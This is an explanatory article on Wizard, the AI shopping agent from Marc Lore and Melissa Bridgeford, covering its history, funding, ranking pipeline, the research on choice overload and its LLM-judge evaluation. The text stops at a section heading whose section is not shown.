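# Wizard, the AI shopping agent founded by Marc Lore and Melissa Bridgeford

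## What Wizard is and how it came to launch

Wizard is a free online service that uses artificial intelligence to recommend products. A shopper describes what they want in ordinary words, and the software returns five products selected from many retailers. Melissa Bridgeford, the chief executive, and Marc Lore, the chairman, founded the New York company behind it, Wizard Commerce, in 2021. The company spent several years selling a system that let brands take orders by text message, then opened Wizard to the public on 11 February 2026.

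Wizard is a shopping agent, software that uses AI to search for products, compare them and sometimes buy them for a shopper. Most people who shop with AI use something else, such as a general-purpose assistant like ChatGPT or Gemini, or an assistant that a retailer runs mainly for its own goods, like Amazon's Rufus or Walmart's Sparky. Wizard does only shopping and has no shop of its own. In an interview for Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026), Bridgeford called it "the first agent that's purpose-built for e-commerce". But the same article mentions Daydream, an AI shopping platform for fashion that had launched the previous June, so Wizard was at most the first to cover many kinds of goods.

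### What a shopper could do at launch

People reached Wizard through a website and signed up with a phone number or an email address. The company's example of a request is "best noise-canceling headphones for gym and travel under $300". For some requests, the software first asked a follow-up question. According to AdExchanger's *Wizard Commerce Launches An AI Shopping Agent*, a search for clothes might lead to prompts about style or size. The software then showed a row of five products, with supporting details and a summary of reviews. A shopper who liked none of them could ask for more or change the request.

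Wizard started with electronics because Bridgeford saw high demand there and buyers who wanted help with specifications. The company had also tuned its ranking for beauty, skin care, kitchen and dining products. Clothes and home goods were available but still needed work, and Wizard didn't offer groceries.

Accounts of the launch differ on whether shoppers could already pay inside Wizard. In its press release, Wizard (2026) announced native checkout, which lets shoppers buy a retailer's product inside the agent instead of on the retailer's site, with the electronics chain Best Buy as the first partner. AdExchanger wrote the same day that every result still had a button leading to a retailer's page, and that Best Buy was the first retailer Wizard was "working with" on the feature. Eight days later, Modern Retail reported that shoppers could buy Best Buy's products without leaving Wizard, while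 most other results linked to retailers' sites. None of the three describes a completed purchase. The most likely explanation is that the feature went live at or just after launch and that AdExchanger's reporter saw the service without it.

### Stylust and Jetblack

Wizard's technology began with shopping by text message. Bridgeford has said the idea came to her while she was working long hours in finance in New York. She was already texting her Uber driver and Instacart shopper, but she had no way to text a shop and buy something. She started Stylust in Austin, Texas, and it launched in 2018.

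Manning, in *Florida Funders backs text-based shopping platform*, described Stylust during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its users could buy clothes, kitchenware, fitness gear and electronics by text from shops as different as Neiman Marcus and Walmart. The service used image recognition to help suggest products, and users could complete an order with a single text. The company claimed more than 1,000 retail partners and had raised a little over $3 million. Earlier that year, it had begun offering retailers a white-label version to run under their own names. So Bridgeford's first product already let people buy from many shops through one service, roughly as Wizard does now, and she had started moving towards selling to retailers before Wizard existed.

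Walmart was testing a similar idea at the same time, in a unit that Lore had set up. Lore had previously headed Quidsi, the company behind Diapers.com, which Amazon acquired (Primack, 2016, *Digging Into Walmart's Deal for Jet.com*). He then founded Jet.com, a general online retailer that reached annualised sales of $1 billion in its first year. Walmart bought Jet.com for about $3 billion in cash and $300 million in shares, and made Lore head of its American online business (Walmart, 2016). Walmart merged Jet.com into its own operations in 2019.

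Jetblack is the closer precedent for Wizard. It came out of Store No. 8, Walmart's incubator for new businesses, which Lore created in 2017, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Appoints New Senior VP Of Store No 8*. Members in parts of New York City paid $600 a year to text requests for almost anything except fresh food. Redman (2020) reports in *Walmart to phase out Jetblack online shopping service* that AI and professional buyers together chose products and texted back recommendations. Everyday goods came from Walmart and Jet.com, and the rest from local brands and shops. Couriers delivered the same or next day at no extra charge, with free gift wrapping, and also collected returns.

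The service was very expensive to run. Fox Business' *Walmart shuts down Jet black personal shopping service* cites *Wall Street Journal* figures showing that Jetblack had fewer than 1,000 customers in 2019 and was losing about $15,000 a year on each of them by that summer. That loss was twenty-five times the membership fee. Jetblack had 350 employees, more than one for every three members. Walmart talked to Microsoft and to venture capital firms about investing, but the talks failed. Jetblack closed on 21 February 2020, and nearly 300 people lost their jobs.

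Few people joined Jetblack. Retail Brew's *Jetblack, Walmart's Personal Shopping Experiment, Is Shutting Down* (2020) points out that New Yorkers already had cheaper delivery services, including Walmart's own, and that these delivered groceries too. The summary of a business school case study, *Walmart's Jetblack*, puts more weight on the failure to scale up. It also reports that enrolment grew after the launch and that early members' favourite part of the service was texting. This suggests that members liked ordering by text and that the problem was what Walmart had to do after each text arrived.

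More than four in five of the staff lost their jobs when Walmart closed the venture, but Eckert (2020), in *Moving Jet black from Incubation into our Broader Business*, wrote that it would "graduate from incubation". That description was partly accurate. Gosby and Essig (2022), in *How Walmart Builds Conversational Shopping to Create Innovative Customer Experiences*, recount how a Walmart team formed that same month built Text to Shop, which let customers order from their local Walmart store by text. It went into public testing in March 2021. Walmart had kept the texting and given up on buying from other shops, whereas Wizard would eventually give up texting and buy from other shops.

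We can infer little about Wizard's costs from Jetblack's failure. Retailers deliver what Wizard's users buy and software picks the products, so Wizard doesn't pay for couriers or professional buyers. It also charges no membership fee. Jetblack's low enrolment is harder to dismiss. The $600 fee and the limit to a single city explain some of it, but Walmart had offered people almost effortless shopping, and most of them carried on as before.

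### From text messages to a shopping agent

Bridgeford told AdExchanger that she and Lore began working together about five years before the launch, when both were considering investing in "conversational commerce", the industry's term for selling through text, chat or voice. They founded Wizard Commerce in 2021. Domain Name Wire's *Marc Lore backed Wizard acquired Wizard.com* (2021) gives the founding date as 1 September, citing the company database Crunchbase. It also cites a TechCrunch report that almost all the staff, apart from some recently hired executives, had come from Stylust. Wizard had also acquired Stylust's text checkout and recommendation software, according to *Conversational Commerce Startup Wizard Raises $50M* (2021), so it was largely Stylust with a new name, chairman and funding.

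News of Wizard's $50 million Series A, a startup's first large round of venture capital, came out on 6 October 2021. PYMNTS's *Wizard Snags $50M in Series A Funding for Conversational Commerce Platform* reports that Tony Florence of the venture firm NEA led the round, and that Lore and a second firm, Accel, took part. Florence, Lore, Bridgeford and Accel's Sameer Gandhi took seats on the board. Wizard planned to hire specialists in machine learning and language processing, as well as sales, finance and operations staff. It spent some of the money on the web address wizard.com.

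Wizard then built a service that let brands sell by text message. A customer signed up through the brand's website, a social media page or an advertisement, and from then on dealt with the brand by text. Bridgeford told ForceBrands that the customer could ask for recommendations and place an order by replying "YES". The same system handled payment, shipping and repeat orders. In MarTech Series' *MarTech Interview with Melissa Bridgeford, Co-founder and CEO of Wizard*, from 2023, she said that human staff took over when a customer needed something the AI model could not manage.

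The company made large claims for this product. Bridgeford told MarTech Series that Chido, a brand of canned cocktails, attributed 44% of its sales to Wizard. The company's description of itself promised conversion rates (the share of visits or searches that end in a purchase) "10x higher than ecommerce". Bridgeford told ForceBrands that the rate was 30% and that more than half of customers bought again. These two conversion figures are at least consistent, since they imply that an ordinary online shop converts about 3% of its visitors.

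All of these figures come from Wizard, and the comparison may make texting look more effective than it is. Someone who has agreed to get texts from a cocktail brand probably likes its cocktails already, while a website's visitors include everyone who clicked on a link. Measuring what texting added would require comparing similar customers with and without it. The Chido figure covers only one brand, which Wizard chose to mention, and 44% of a small company's sales may be very few orders. The tenfold claim also appears on the jobs page of Accel, an investor in Wizard, but in Wizard's own words.

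Lazarus (2026), in *Marc Lore and Melissa Bridgeford’s Wizard emerges from stealth*, writes that Wizard "quietly pivoted" to consumers as generative AI took off, and that it ran a private beta with a limited group of users to measure engagement and conversion. Lazarus does not date the change, but Bridgeford was still promoting the text product to marketers in 2023, so the consumer agent is very unlikely to have been the main business before then.

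This contradicts a claim from launch day, when Wizard (2026), summarising a National Retail Federation story, wrote of "nearly five years in private beta". The company was then less than four and a half years old and had spent a good part of that time openly selling text messaging to brands. Five years is about right only if counted from when Bridgeford and Lore began working on the idea.

The change of course also raises some doubt about the earlier sales claims, since it would be strange to abandon a product that really converted at ten times the rate of the web. Perhaps the rate was real but the market was small, or perhaps the founders saw a larger opportunity once people had got used to typing long questions into chatbots. The company has published nothing that would settle the question.

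### Funding since 2021, and the missing figures

AdExchanger's launch article wrongly says that Wizard "hasn't raised a funding round". PYMNTS and others reported the $50 million round in 2021, naming the investors and board members. Lazarus and Modern Retail repeated it at the launch, Accel mentions it on its own site, and Wizard (2026) described itself that same day as "Backed by a $50M Series A led by NEA". AdExchanger may have meant that Wizard raised no new money with the launch, which seems to be correct.

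Months later, Wizard had apparently still raised only one round, of $50 million. Its profile on the jobs site Simplify, which carries company news up to August 2026, lists that round and total, and no later round had been announced by early December 2026. Wizard also hadn't published how many people use the service or how much they buy through it. Lazarus asked about its recent finances and got no comment. In PYMNTS's *Wizard's CEO*, a long interview from May 2026, Bridgeford quotes percentages about AI shopping in general but none about Wizard's own customers.

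By a rough estimate, the $50 million that Wizard raised in October 2021 would run out around October 2026. Accel and Simplify both list 51 to 200 employees, though their pages still describe the old text product and may be out of date. If Wizard has 51 employees, the low end of that range, and each costs $200,000 a year with everything included, it spends about $10 million a year. Fees from brands or a smaller payroll may have made the money last longer, and Lore could have put in more of his own without announcing it. Otherwise, Wizard needs either substantial income from its shopping agent or new investors, and it has reported neither.

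## How a shopper's question becomes five products

Wizard will earn that income only if shoppers like the five products it picks. Its launch example, "best noise-canceling headphones for gym and travel under $300", is a useful request to follow through the software because it contains a firm price limit, a technical feature and two uses that call for rather different headphones.

Wizard has disclosed the outline of the process but few details. The company says its software combines live searches with research done in advance, draws on thousands of structured product attributes (fields such as battery life or water resistance), and ranks products in several stages. In an interview with the technology site Unite.AI, Wizard said the ranking weighs relevance, quality, popularity and value. How much each one counts depends on the request. Wizard's engineers have also published short accounts of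 some of the models involved. The company calls its ranking system proprietary and hasn't published the weights, so the best guide to the rest is what other companies have written about similar systems, though several of those companies sell the tools they recommend.

### Reading the request

The software must first turn the shopper's sentence into something it can search with. *How We Got 6x Throughput on Our ML Serving Stack* (Mocherla, 2026) lists the models behind Wizard's recommendations, three of which process the shopper's words. Intent classification identifies the kind of request, here a search for a type of product rather than a question about one particular pair. Structured extraction pulls out the requirements. Named entity recognition finds brand and product names, though this request has none.

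In *An LLM Query Understanding Service*, Willison describes a small open-source language model that turns the search "red loveseat" into two fields, an item type and a colour. The model is instructed to leave out anything the user didn't specify. The same extraction would turn the headphones request into a product type (headphones), a feature (noise cancelling), a maximum price ($300) and two uses (gym and travel).

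The uses are the difficult part, because few manufacturers list "gym" as a specification. The software has to infer that gym headphones should resist sweat and stay on during exercise, and that a traveller probably wants a long battery life and a pair that folds up. Large language models have learned much of this from their training text. Instacart's *Building The Intent Engine* explains that this is partly why the grocery delivery company moved from single-task models to large language models, which it then trained further on its own data. Wizard checks for implied requirements as well as stated ones when it grades its recommendations, according to a case study by SuperAnnotate, which supplies its grading software. It presumably does the same in live searches.

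Some of Wizard's design is a little old-fashioned. *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026) advises companies that build on Anthropic's Claude models to let one large model handle the whole conversation, without a separate classifier to sort requests first. It reports that this gave better answers in several companies' systems. But it also advises companies to keep their existing search and ranking software and let the large model call it for ranked results. Wizard's smaller models could be that kind of search software.

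Small models are also cheap, which matters for a free service. *Wizard introduces a Query Understanding layer to cut latency*, an automated digest of company news from Distill Intelligence, reports that Wizard built a new layer for interpreting requests at about 96% lower cost. The digest doesn't give the earlier cost, so the large saving may only mean that the old version was wasteful.

Wizard may then ask a follow-up question. For headphones, it might ask whether the shopper wants earbuds or a pair that covers the ears, since earbuds are easier to exercise in and larger headphones are often better on a long flight. One answer could rule out half the candidates. But each question also gives the shopper a chance to leave, so a well-designed agent should ask only when the answer would change the results a lot. If it doesn't ask, it has to guess or split its five picks between the two types.

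### Finding candidates and applying the limits

Searching only for matching words would miss too many products, because a shop may write "ANC" where the shopper wrote "noise-canceling". A shop may also describe cheaper earphones as "noise-isolating", which sounds similar but only means that they block the ear. Wizard therefore also uses what Mocherla calls dense embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software can compute an embedding for every product in advance. When a request comes in, it computes an embedding for the request and retrieves the products whose embeddings are closest.

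This division of labour is probably what Wizard means by combining live retrieval with earlier research. The weight of a pair of headphones won't change, and a magazine's verdict on them rarely does, so Wizard can collect both before anyone asks. It needs to check prices and stock much closer to the time of the question.

The advance work also makes the service faster. Elastic's *AI shopping agents* describes how a language model loses time when it has to discover how a shop organises its goods during the conversation. The model might filter for "knitwear" when the shop's category is "Knitwear & Jumpers", get no results and have to try again. Elastic, which sells search software, roughly estimates that each exploratory step takes 0.6 to 1 second, so three steps can add two or three seconds before the real search begins. It proposes preparing an index that connects shoppers' words to the exact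 values in the catalogue. Wizard's structured attributes could do the same across many shops.

That is harder for Wizard than for a single retailer, which can settle on its own names for colours and categories. Wizard has to reconcile the names that different retailers use. It describes its attributes as "enriched", which suggests that it adds to what retailers supply. In systems like this, a language model commonly uses descriptions, specification sheets and reviews to fill in missing fields. If reviewers keep mentioning that a pair of running shoes held up on a wet run, the software can record some water resistance even if the shop's page doesn't list it.

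The $300 limit has to be handled separately because embeddings capture similarity, and a $349 pair of headphones is very similar to a $299 pair. Fin's *How we built an AI shopping agent around ecommerce product catalogs* gives the example of a request for blue shirts under $50. If the search returns a fixed number of results and price is only part of the text, expensive shirts with well-matched descriptions take the places of shirts under $50. Fin, which sells a shopping agent to retailers, removes everything over the limit before ranking starts. Wizard hasn't described its filter, but it needs something equivalent, because a shopper who is shown a $349 pair will reasonably doubt the other four recommendations.

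Missing information causes a less noticeable problem. Suppose the filter requires sweat resistance and a shop has left that field blank. If the software treats the blank as a failure, it may remove a suitable pair, and if it treats the blank as a pass, it lets some unsuitable pairs through. A PYMNTS article based on a May interview with Bridgeford says that products with poor data won't show up at all. Good headphones from a small brand with badly completed product pages may therefore lose to average ones from a company with a large data team.

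### Ranking the candidates

After filtering, hundreds of headphones may remain. Wizard ranks them in several stages because the most accurate method is too slow to use on all of them. Comparing embeddings is fast because the software has already computed the products' embeddings, but this method does not process the request and the product together. A cross-encoder is a model that takes in both texts at once and produces a score for how well they match. It can give a product a lower score for this shopper because a review says "not suitable for the gym", while an embedding may capture only that both texts mention gyms. The cross-encoder is slower because it must run a new calculation for every product.

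Wizard's cross-encoder is small for a language model, with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Machine Learning at Scale's *LinkedIn Architecture for Production-Scale LLM Semantic Search* describes a similar design at LinkedIn, which retrieves candidates with embeddings and then ranks them with a model of the same size.

Mocherla reports that over four months Wizard raised the number of requests one graphics processor could put through this model from 349 to 2,195 a second. Ranking 200 candidates for one shopper takes 200 comparisons. If each request in Mocherla's figures is one comparison, one processor went from fewer than two searches a second to about eleven. Wizard's models had also started having problems at 500 simultaneous users and could now handle 5,000 without failures, though that many people may never have used Wizard at once.

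Match is one of the four signals, and the software still has to combine it with quality, popularity and value. The simplest way is to score each product on each signal, multiply each score by a weight and add them up. Wizard's real method may be more complicated, but an invented example of the simple method shows how much the ranking depends on the weights.

In a hypothetical example, the software ranks three pairs of headphones using scores out of ten. Pair A covers the ears, costs $279 and has the best sound and noise cancelling. Pair B is a set of sweat-resistant earbuds for $129. Pair C is a light, foldable pair for $199 that does everything fairly well but few people have heard of. For any headphones request, relevance gets 40% of the weight and popularity gets 10%. For the gym, value gets 30% and quality 20%, on the assumption that people don't want to ruin an expensive pair. For travel,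 quality gets 40% and value 10%, on the assumption that quality matters most.

| Pair | Relevance | Quality | Popularity | Value | Total for gym | Total for travel | Total for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: over-ear, $279 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 6.9 | **7.7** | 7.3 |
| B: earbuds, $129 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 9 | **7.8** | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| C: foldable, $199 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7.6 | 7.6 | **7.6** |

For the gym, pair B comes first with a total of 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 7 + 0.3 × 9, or 7.8. Changing the request to travel reverses the order and puts pair A first. The shopper in Wizard's example wants both. If the software averages the two sets of weights, pair C wins, although it came second for each use.

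The headphones are the same across the columns, and their order changes only because of different assumptions about what the shopper cares about, which the shopper can't see. In a real system the relevance scores would probably change too, since earbuds suit a gym better than a plane, and that would make the orders differ more.

The example also shows why the price limit can't be just another weight. A fourth pair at $329, with scores of 9, 10, 9 and 4, would total 8.3 for both uses and beat all the others despite its low score for value.

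These may not be exactly the signals Wizard uses. PYMNTS lists them as relevance, product quality, brand signals and trends. Popularity and trends may well be the same thing, but this list has brand in place of value. A ranking that rewards well-known brands would hurt pair C, while one that rewards value would help pair B. Wizard's launch statement mentions "a focus on trusted brands and retailers", so brand probably has some effect. Since August, under a pilot, the software can also use Mastercard's figures on spending in the shopper's area. Wizard (2026) used the same headphones as its example when it announced the pilot.

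### Showing the five

The five highest-scoring products may be too similar to show together. The top three, for example, could be the same headphones in black, white and blue. Fin reports that in catalogues with many versions of each product, one item can fill most of the results. Wizard evidently tries to prevent this, because the people who grade its recommendations check whether each set is varied, as well as relevant and of good quality. The software probably gives fourth or fifth place to a slightly lower-scoring product that differs from the others.

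Shazal and Koen recommend that the language model pass a structured list of its choices to ordinary software, which checks the list, adds to it and draws the page, instead of writing out the product display itself. The price on the screen can then come straight from the catalogue, which gives the model less opportunity to invent one. This arrangement also leaves a record of the layout, so the agent can understand a reply such as "the third one, but cheaper". Wizard hasn't said whether it works this way.

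Review summaries are useful because few shoppers will read 2,000 reviews of a pair of headphones, but a summary can omit what a particular shopper needs. If 5% of reviewers complain that the headphones slip off during exercise, a general summary may leave that out, even though it's what someone buying them for the gym most needs to know. A good summary should therefore depend on the request, which means writing at least part of it after the shopper asks.

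### Duplicates, stale prices and fake reviews

An assistant that covers many shops faces difficulties that a single retailer's assistant mostly avoids. The first is recognising when two shops sell the same product. If the software misses a match, the same headphones may take up several of the five places, with their reviews split among the listings. If it matches too loosely, it may attach last year's reviews to this year's model, or compare the price of a new pair with that of a refurbished one.

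Manufacturers' barcodes often show whether two listings are for the same product. But some sellers leave the code out, others bundle the headphones with a case under their own code, and successive models can have names that differ by a single character. In those cases, software has to compare titles, photographs and specifications and estimate how likely the listings are to match. After merging the listings, it must also decide which shop to send the buyer to, which affects how much money the shops make.

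An out-of-date price can cause two errors, and shoppers notice only the first. If a $289 pair goes up to $319, Wizard may still recommend it, and the shopper finds the higher price on the retailer's page. If a $329 pair drops to $279 in a sale, the old price will keep it out of the results, and the shopper never learns that it was available. Checking the final candidates' prices just before showing them fixes only the first error, because the discounted pair never became a candidate. A system could start with a looser limit, perhaps $350, and then apply the shopper's actual limit at the end using fresh prices.

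Stock causes a similar problem. Elastic gives the example of an agent that suggests filtering by size 8 when that size has sold out. Both problems are smaller when retailers send Wizard their data directly, as Best Buy does. According to Modern Retail, this makes Wizard's listings for those shops more accurate and reliable.

Fake reviews are probably the hardest to deal with. They can raise a product's scores for both quality and popularity, then appear in the summary as the opinion of satisfied customers. Clumsy grammar and repeated phrases used to give many of them away, but a language model can now write a thousand fluent reviews that all differ. Better evidence includes whether the reviewer bought the product and whether hundreds of reviews arrived on the same day. Retailers have that information, but an outside agent may see little more than the review text and star ratings.

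Wizard also draws on editorial and social media content, which Lazarus describes as "trusted". This gives it some protection against fake reviews, because a seller would have to manipulate several kinds of source at once. But many publishers of "best headphones" lists earn commission on the products they recommend, and AI can write those lists too. Wizard's launch statement doesn't explain how Wizard decides which sources to trust. In the example above, raising pair B's quality score by half a point would move it past pair C, so a modest number of fake reviews could change the winner.

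### Which products Wizard handles well

These difficulties help explain why Wizard launched with electronics working well, clothes unfinished and no groceries. Headphones suit the method well because they have published specifications, plenty of reviews and a model number, and the product is the same in every shop.

Clothes are much harder. A jacket's fit depends on the buyer's body, and other people's reviews can't settle whether the buyer will like how it looks. The follow-up prompts about style and size that AdExchanger described address part of this. Groceries would be difficult because their prices and stock vary between local stores and can change within hours.

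Wizard has apparently not announced any new product category since then. Bridgeford told Lazarus in February that launches with clothing and beauty retailers were coming, but these seem to concern native checkout rather than how well the software searches those categories. A month later, Wizard (2026) said it was still preparing for native checkout in other major categories. Its search results for clothing and home goods may have improved without an announcement.

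### Do shoppers want only five?

Bridgeford gives two reasons for the short list. She told Modern Retail that shoppers are "really overwhelmed by choice" and tired of moving between tabs, marketplaces and social media to buy one thing. In the PYMNTS interview, she added that the growing mass of ratings and reviews has left consumers to do all the research. Any short list should help people who are put off buying by the number of options, but it relieves them of the research only if the products are well chosen.

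For the first problem, Lazarus cites a survey by the consulting firm Accenture in which 74% of respondents had abandoned an online shopping cart in the previous three months because they felt bombarded and overwhelmed. Accenture's *The empowered consumer* (2024) states the finding more broadly, saying that 74% "walked away from purchases" in the last quarter of 2023 because they felt overwhelmed. That summary doesn't mention carts. According to Hospitality Net, the survey covered 19,000 consumers in 12 countries and dealt with travel as well as retail, so some of the abandoned purchases may have been travel bookings.

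The survey is weak evidence for a limit of five products. It counted people who had walked away from a purchase even once in three months, and people are often poor judges of why they didn't buy. Three quarters of respondents felt bombarded by advertising, which is a complaint about what they saw as well as how much. Accenture also advises companies on using AI, and its report urges brands to adopt generative AI as the answer.

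Experiments give better evidence, and the best known is about jam. In *When Choice is Demotivating* (2000), the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper describe a tasting table they set up in an expensive Californian grocery store. Sometimes it held 24 jams and sometimes six. Everyone who came to the table got a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of them bought a jar, compared with 30% of those who saw six. People who had seen the small display could still use the coupon on the brand's other jams. Wizard is rather similar, since a shopper who dislikes the first five products can ask for more.

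Iyengar and Lepper also had people choose from either six or 30 chocolates. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it harder, and they were less satisfied with what they picked, rating it 5.5 out of 7 on average, against 6.3 for those with six. At the end, 48% of the people who had chosen from six accepted a box of chocolates as payment instead of money, compared with 12% of those who had chosen from 30.

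Later research made these results look much less general. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments, many of them unpublished, with 5,036 participants in total. On average, the experiments compared about seven options with 34. The mean effect of the larger selection was virtually zero, but results varied widely, and in some experiments people did better with more options. Scheibehenne had also repeated the jam study in an upscale German supermarket and found no harm from the larger display. Greifeneder had likewise failed to replicate the chocolate result.

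Results from real shops are similar. Scheibehenne and colleagues note that when retailers reduced their ranges, sales sometimes rose but in many cases fell or stayed the same. The three researchers had already tested factors that might bring out the effect, such as cultural differences or a personal tendency to hunt for the perfect option. The British Psychological Society reports that only having to justify the choice made any difference.

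A large selection could still hurt in some situations and help in others even if the average effect is zero. Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman argued this in *Choice Overload* (2015), a later meta-analysis of 99 results from about 7,200 people. They found that a large selection is more likely to cause trouble when the options are hard to compare, the task is difficult (because of time pressure, for instance), people are unsure what they want, or they mean to buy rather than browse. Once they accounted for these conditions, the effect was reliable.

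Somebody who wants headphones for the gym and for travel, and who can't tell noise-cancelling specifications apart, meets most of those conditions. Bridgeford's argument is therefore fairly strong for the category she started with. It's weaker for a shopper who already knows which model to buy and only wants the lowest price, and weaker still for people who enjoy looking through clothes. They may want 50 results and would find five at a time a nuisance.

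These experiments don't show that five is the right number. Their small selections mostly had five or six options, so Wizard's limit is within the range that researchers have tested. But the experiments compared those selections with ones of about 30, and an online shopper can already shorten a long list by sorting and filtering. Nor did participants rely on software to choose the small selection. A shorter list of headphones doesn't help a shopper much if it leaves out the pair that would have suited them best, so the case for five depends mainly on how good Wizard's ranking is.

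### From five products to one

Bridgeford wants to go beyond offering five products. She told PYMNTS that in future Wizard "might just send you the one because we know it's what you want". PYMNTS said this could be the smoothest shopping experience ever designed, "a consumer autonomy nightmare", or some of both.

Research on choice overload gives this plan little support. The small selections in those studies still let people compare several products, so a finding that six jams sell better than 24 doesn't show how one jam would sell. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a more recent and more relevant study, a large field experiment in which two items seemed to be the best number for turning motivated shoppers into buyers. That suggests Wizard could show fewer than five products, but it's also a reason to show more than one. A second product would let a shopper see what the extra $80 buys.

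Mistakes in the ranking would also matter far more if Wizard recommended only one product. In the example, pair C beat pair B by 0.1 points, on weights that were guesses about the shopper. When Wizard shows five products, both pairs are in the row and the shopper can pick the earbuds. If it sends only one, the shopper never sees them. Wizard would also learn less about the shopper. Choosing the cheapest of five products reveals something about a person's budget, but turning down a single product doesn't show whether the problem was the price, the brand or the colour.

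Wizard hopes to make up for this by knowing each customer much better, including their favourite brands, their budget and, as Lazarus reports, the size of their dog. That could easily be enough for dog food, since an owner whose dog liked last month's bag only needs to see that one product. It would probably help less with headphones, which most people buy every few years. By the next purchase, the old models have gone and the shopper may have given up the gym.

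## How Wizard tests its recommendations

At first, Wizard relied on people to judge how often its recommendations were good. SuperAnnotate reports that 18 evaluators graded the relevance, quality and variety of the results for every live query. Each review took about four minutes.

Eighteen evaluators working seven-hour days could review about 1,900 queries a day. Wizard can't have handled many more than that while people were still checking all of them, which puts a rough limit on how many people were using it at the time. This was probably during the private beta, since Wizard's chief technology officer said the system that replaced full human review was "accelerating our launch".

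That system is an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of another AI system. SuperAnnotate's *Case studies* page dates its account of the judge to 16 March 2026. In April, two Wizard engineers, Shivaram and Kale, described the method in *Structure, Uncertainty, and the Flywheel* and claimed "near-human accuracy". The delivery company DoorDash made the same change, replacing periodic human grading of its search results with an LLM judge that runs continuously, partly because it had no record of clicks for new kinds of request such as "cozy date night dinner".

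### How the judge works

Shivaram and Kale give "waterproof", "wide fit" and "under $150" as examples of requirements, all of which could come from a search for walking boots. One model extracts them from the request, along with implied ones such as a sole with good grip. A second model, the judge, checks the recommended boots against each requirement separately. The system then combines the answers into a verdict on whether the boots suit the request. Engineers can also use the separate checks to see whether Wizard tends to go wrong on waterproofing or on width.

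The judge is a version of Nemotron 3 Nano, an open Nvidia model with 30 billion parameters. Wizard trained both the judge and the extraction model further on its earlier evaluation data. SuperAnnotate reports that the judge then agreed with human experts 91% of the time. SuperAnnotate describes the improvement both as more than six percentage points and as 7%. Both figures fit if the judge agreed about 85% of the time before this training, in which case the training removed roughly two fifths of its disagreements with the experts.

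Research on a related task suggests that this training was worthwhile. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested how well language models predict people's preferences between two AI answers that contain advertising. A small model trained on human preferences did better than a majority vote of eight models without that training.

Wizard also estimates how much it can trust each verdict. It runs the judge five times on the same boots at different randomness settings. If three runs accept the boots as wide and two don't, the verdict is doubtful. A separate classifier combines this disagreement with other signals, including the judge's stated confidence, and sends the most doubtful cases to people. Wizard uses their corrections to train the judge and the models that search and rank products.

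At least for the cases that go to people, the review must happen after the shopper has seen the results, since shoppers wouldn't wait four minutes for them. It can improve later searches, but it doesn't stop a bad recommendation from reaching the person who asked.

### What the 69% refers to

Shivaram and Kale's main claim is that the system catches "up to 69% of AI mistakes while reviewing just 25% of cases". SuperAnnotate's figures suggest that these mistakes are the judge's wrong verdicts, although most readers would probably take them to be Wizard's bad recommendations.

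If the judge agrees with people 91% of the time and the human answers are correct, it is wrong on about 90 of every 1,000 recommendations. Finding 69% of those errors would leave 28, for an accuracy of 97.2%. SuperAnnotate reports a "residual accuracy" of just over 96% and a "quality delta" of 3.5% but defines neither. Both seem to describe the same result, with 96.5% of verdicts correct after human review and 3.5% still wrong. People would then have caught about 61% of the judge's errors, which is consistent with a claim of "up to 69%".

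Suppose the judge grades 1,000 recommendations and gets 100 wrong. People review the 250 verdicts with the lowest confidence estimates and find 69 of the errors, leaving 31 among the verdicts they don't review. If they had picked 250 verdicts at random, they would have found about 25 errors, so the confidence estimates help them find almost three times as many with the same number of reviews. About 28% of the low-confidence verdicts are wrong, compared with 4% of the rest.

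Some of the other headline results are probably this same result restated. Reviewing a quarter of cases saves 75% of the annotation time and can let a team finish four times as fast, which may be what SuperAnnotate means by "400% faster iteration cycles".

But the judge's accuracy doesn't measure the quality of Wizard's recommendations. The judge makes a mistake if it rejects good boots, but not if it rejects boots that Wizard should never have shown. The share of recommendations that pass the review would be more useful to a shopper. Wizard must have that figure, because the system exists to produce it, but it hasn't published it.

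### How good is 91% agreement?

Whether a high agreement rate means a judge is good depends on how many of the recommendations were bad. Suppose people consider 900 of 1,000 recommendations good and 100 bad. A judge that approved everything would agree with them 90% of the time without catching any of the bad ones. A judge that approved 855 of the good ones and rejected 55 of the bad ones would reach 91% agreement while letting almost half of the bad ones through.

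Researchers often use Cohen's kappa to correct for this. It is 0 when two graders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The second judge in the example would have a kappa of 0.5. If half of the recommendations had been bad, the same 91% agreement could have meant a kappa of 0.82. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges that check AI answers for safety had high raw agreement because they labelled most answers "safe", even though they weren't reliable. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) criticises the wider field for depending on raw agreement.

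SuperAnnotate doesn't give a kappa, the size of the test set or the share of bad recommendations in it. It also doesn't say how often Wizard's human graders agree with one another, and "near-human" means little without that rate. The judge is about as good as a person if two people agree on 91% of cases, but it makes far more errors than they do if they agree on 98%.

It is also unclear whether the 91% applies to whole recommendations or to single requirements. With three requirements and independent errors, a judge that is right about each one 91% of the time would get all three right only 75% of the time (0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91). It would need to be right about each one 97% of the time to get all three right 91% of the time. The judge is designed mainly to assess relevance, and SuperAnnotate doesn't explain whether it also grades quality and variety or whether people still do.

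Other studies of shopping agents give some reason for optimism about AI judges. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tests agents that fill a basket on a budget. It compared three recent models, each acting as a judge, with people's answers to 700 small questions about 30 of one agent's outputs. Each model agreed with the people at least 97% of the time. Agreement was lower, but still above 91%, on more subjective questions about response quality. Wizard splits a request into specific requirements, so its judge's questions are probably closer to the easier, less subjective kind.

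Some parts of a shopping conversation don't split up so well. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) used two leading models to grade the same 300 shopping and grocery trials. Their grades matched closely on whether an agent had used its software tools correctly, but less closely on which conversations contained an unnecessary question or lacked a necessary one, even where the average scores were similar. Wizard would have the same difficulty grading its follow-up questions.

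### Why five runs are worth less than five judges

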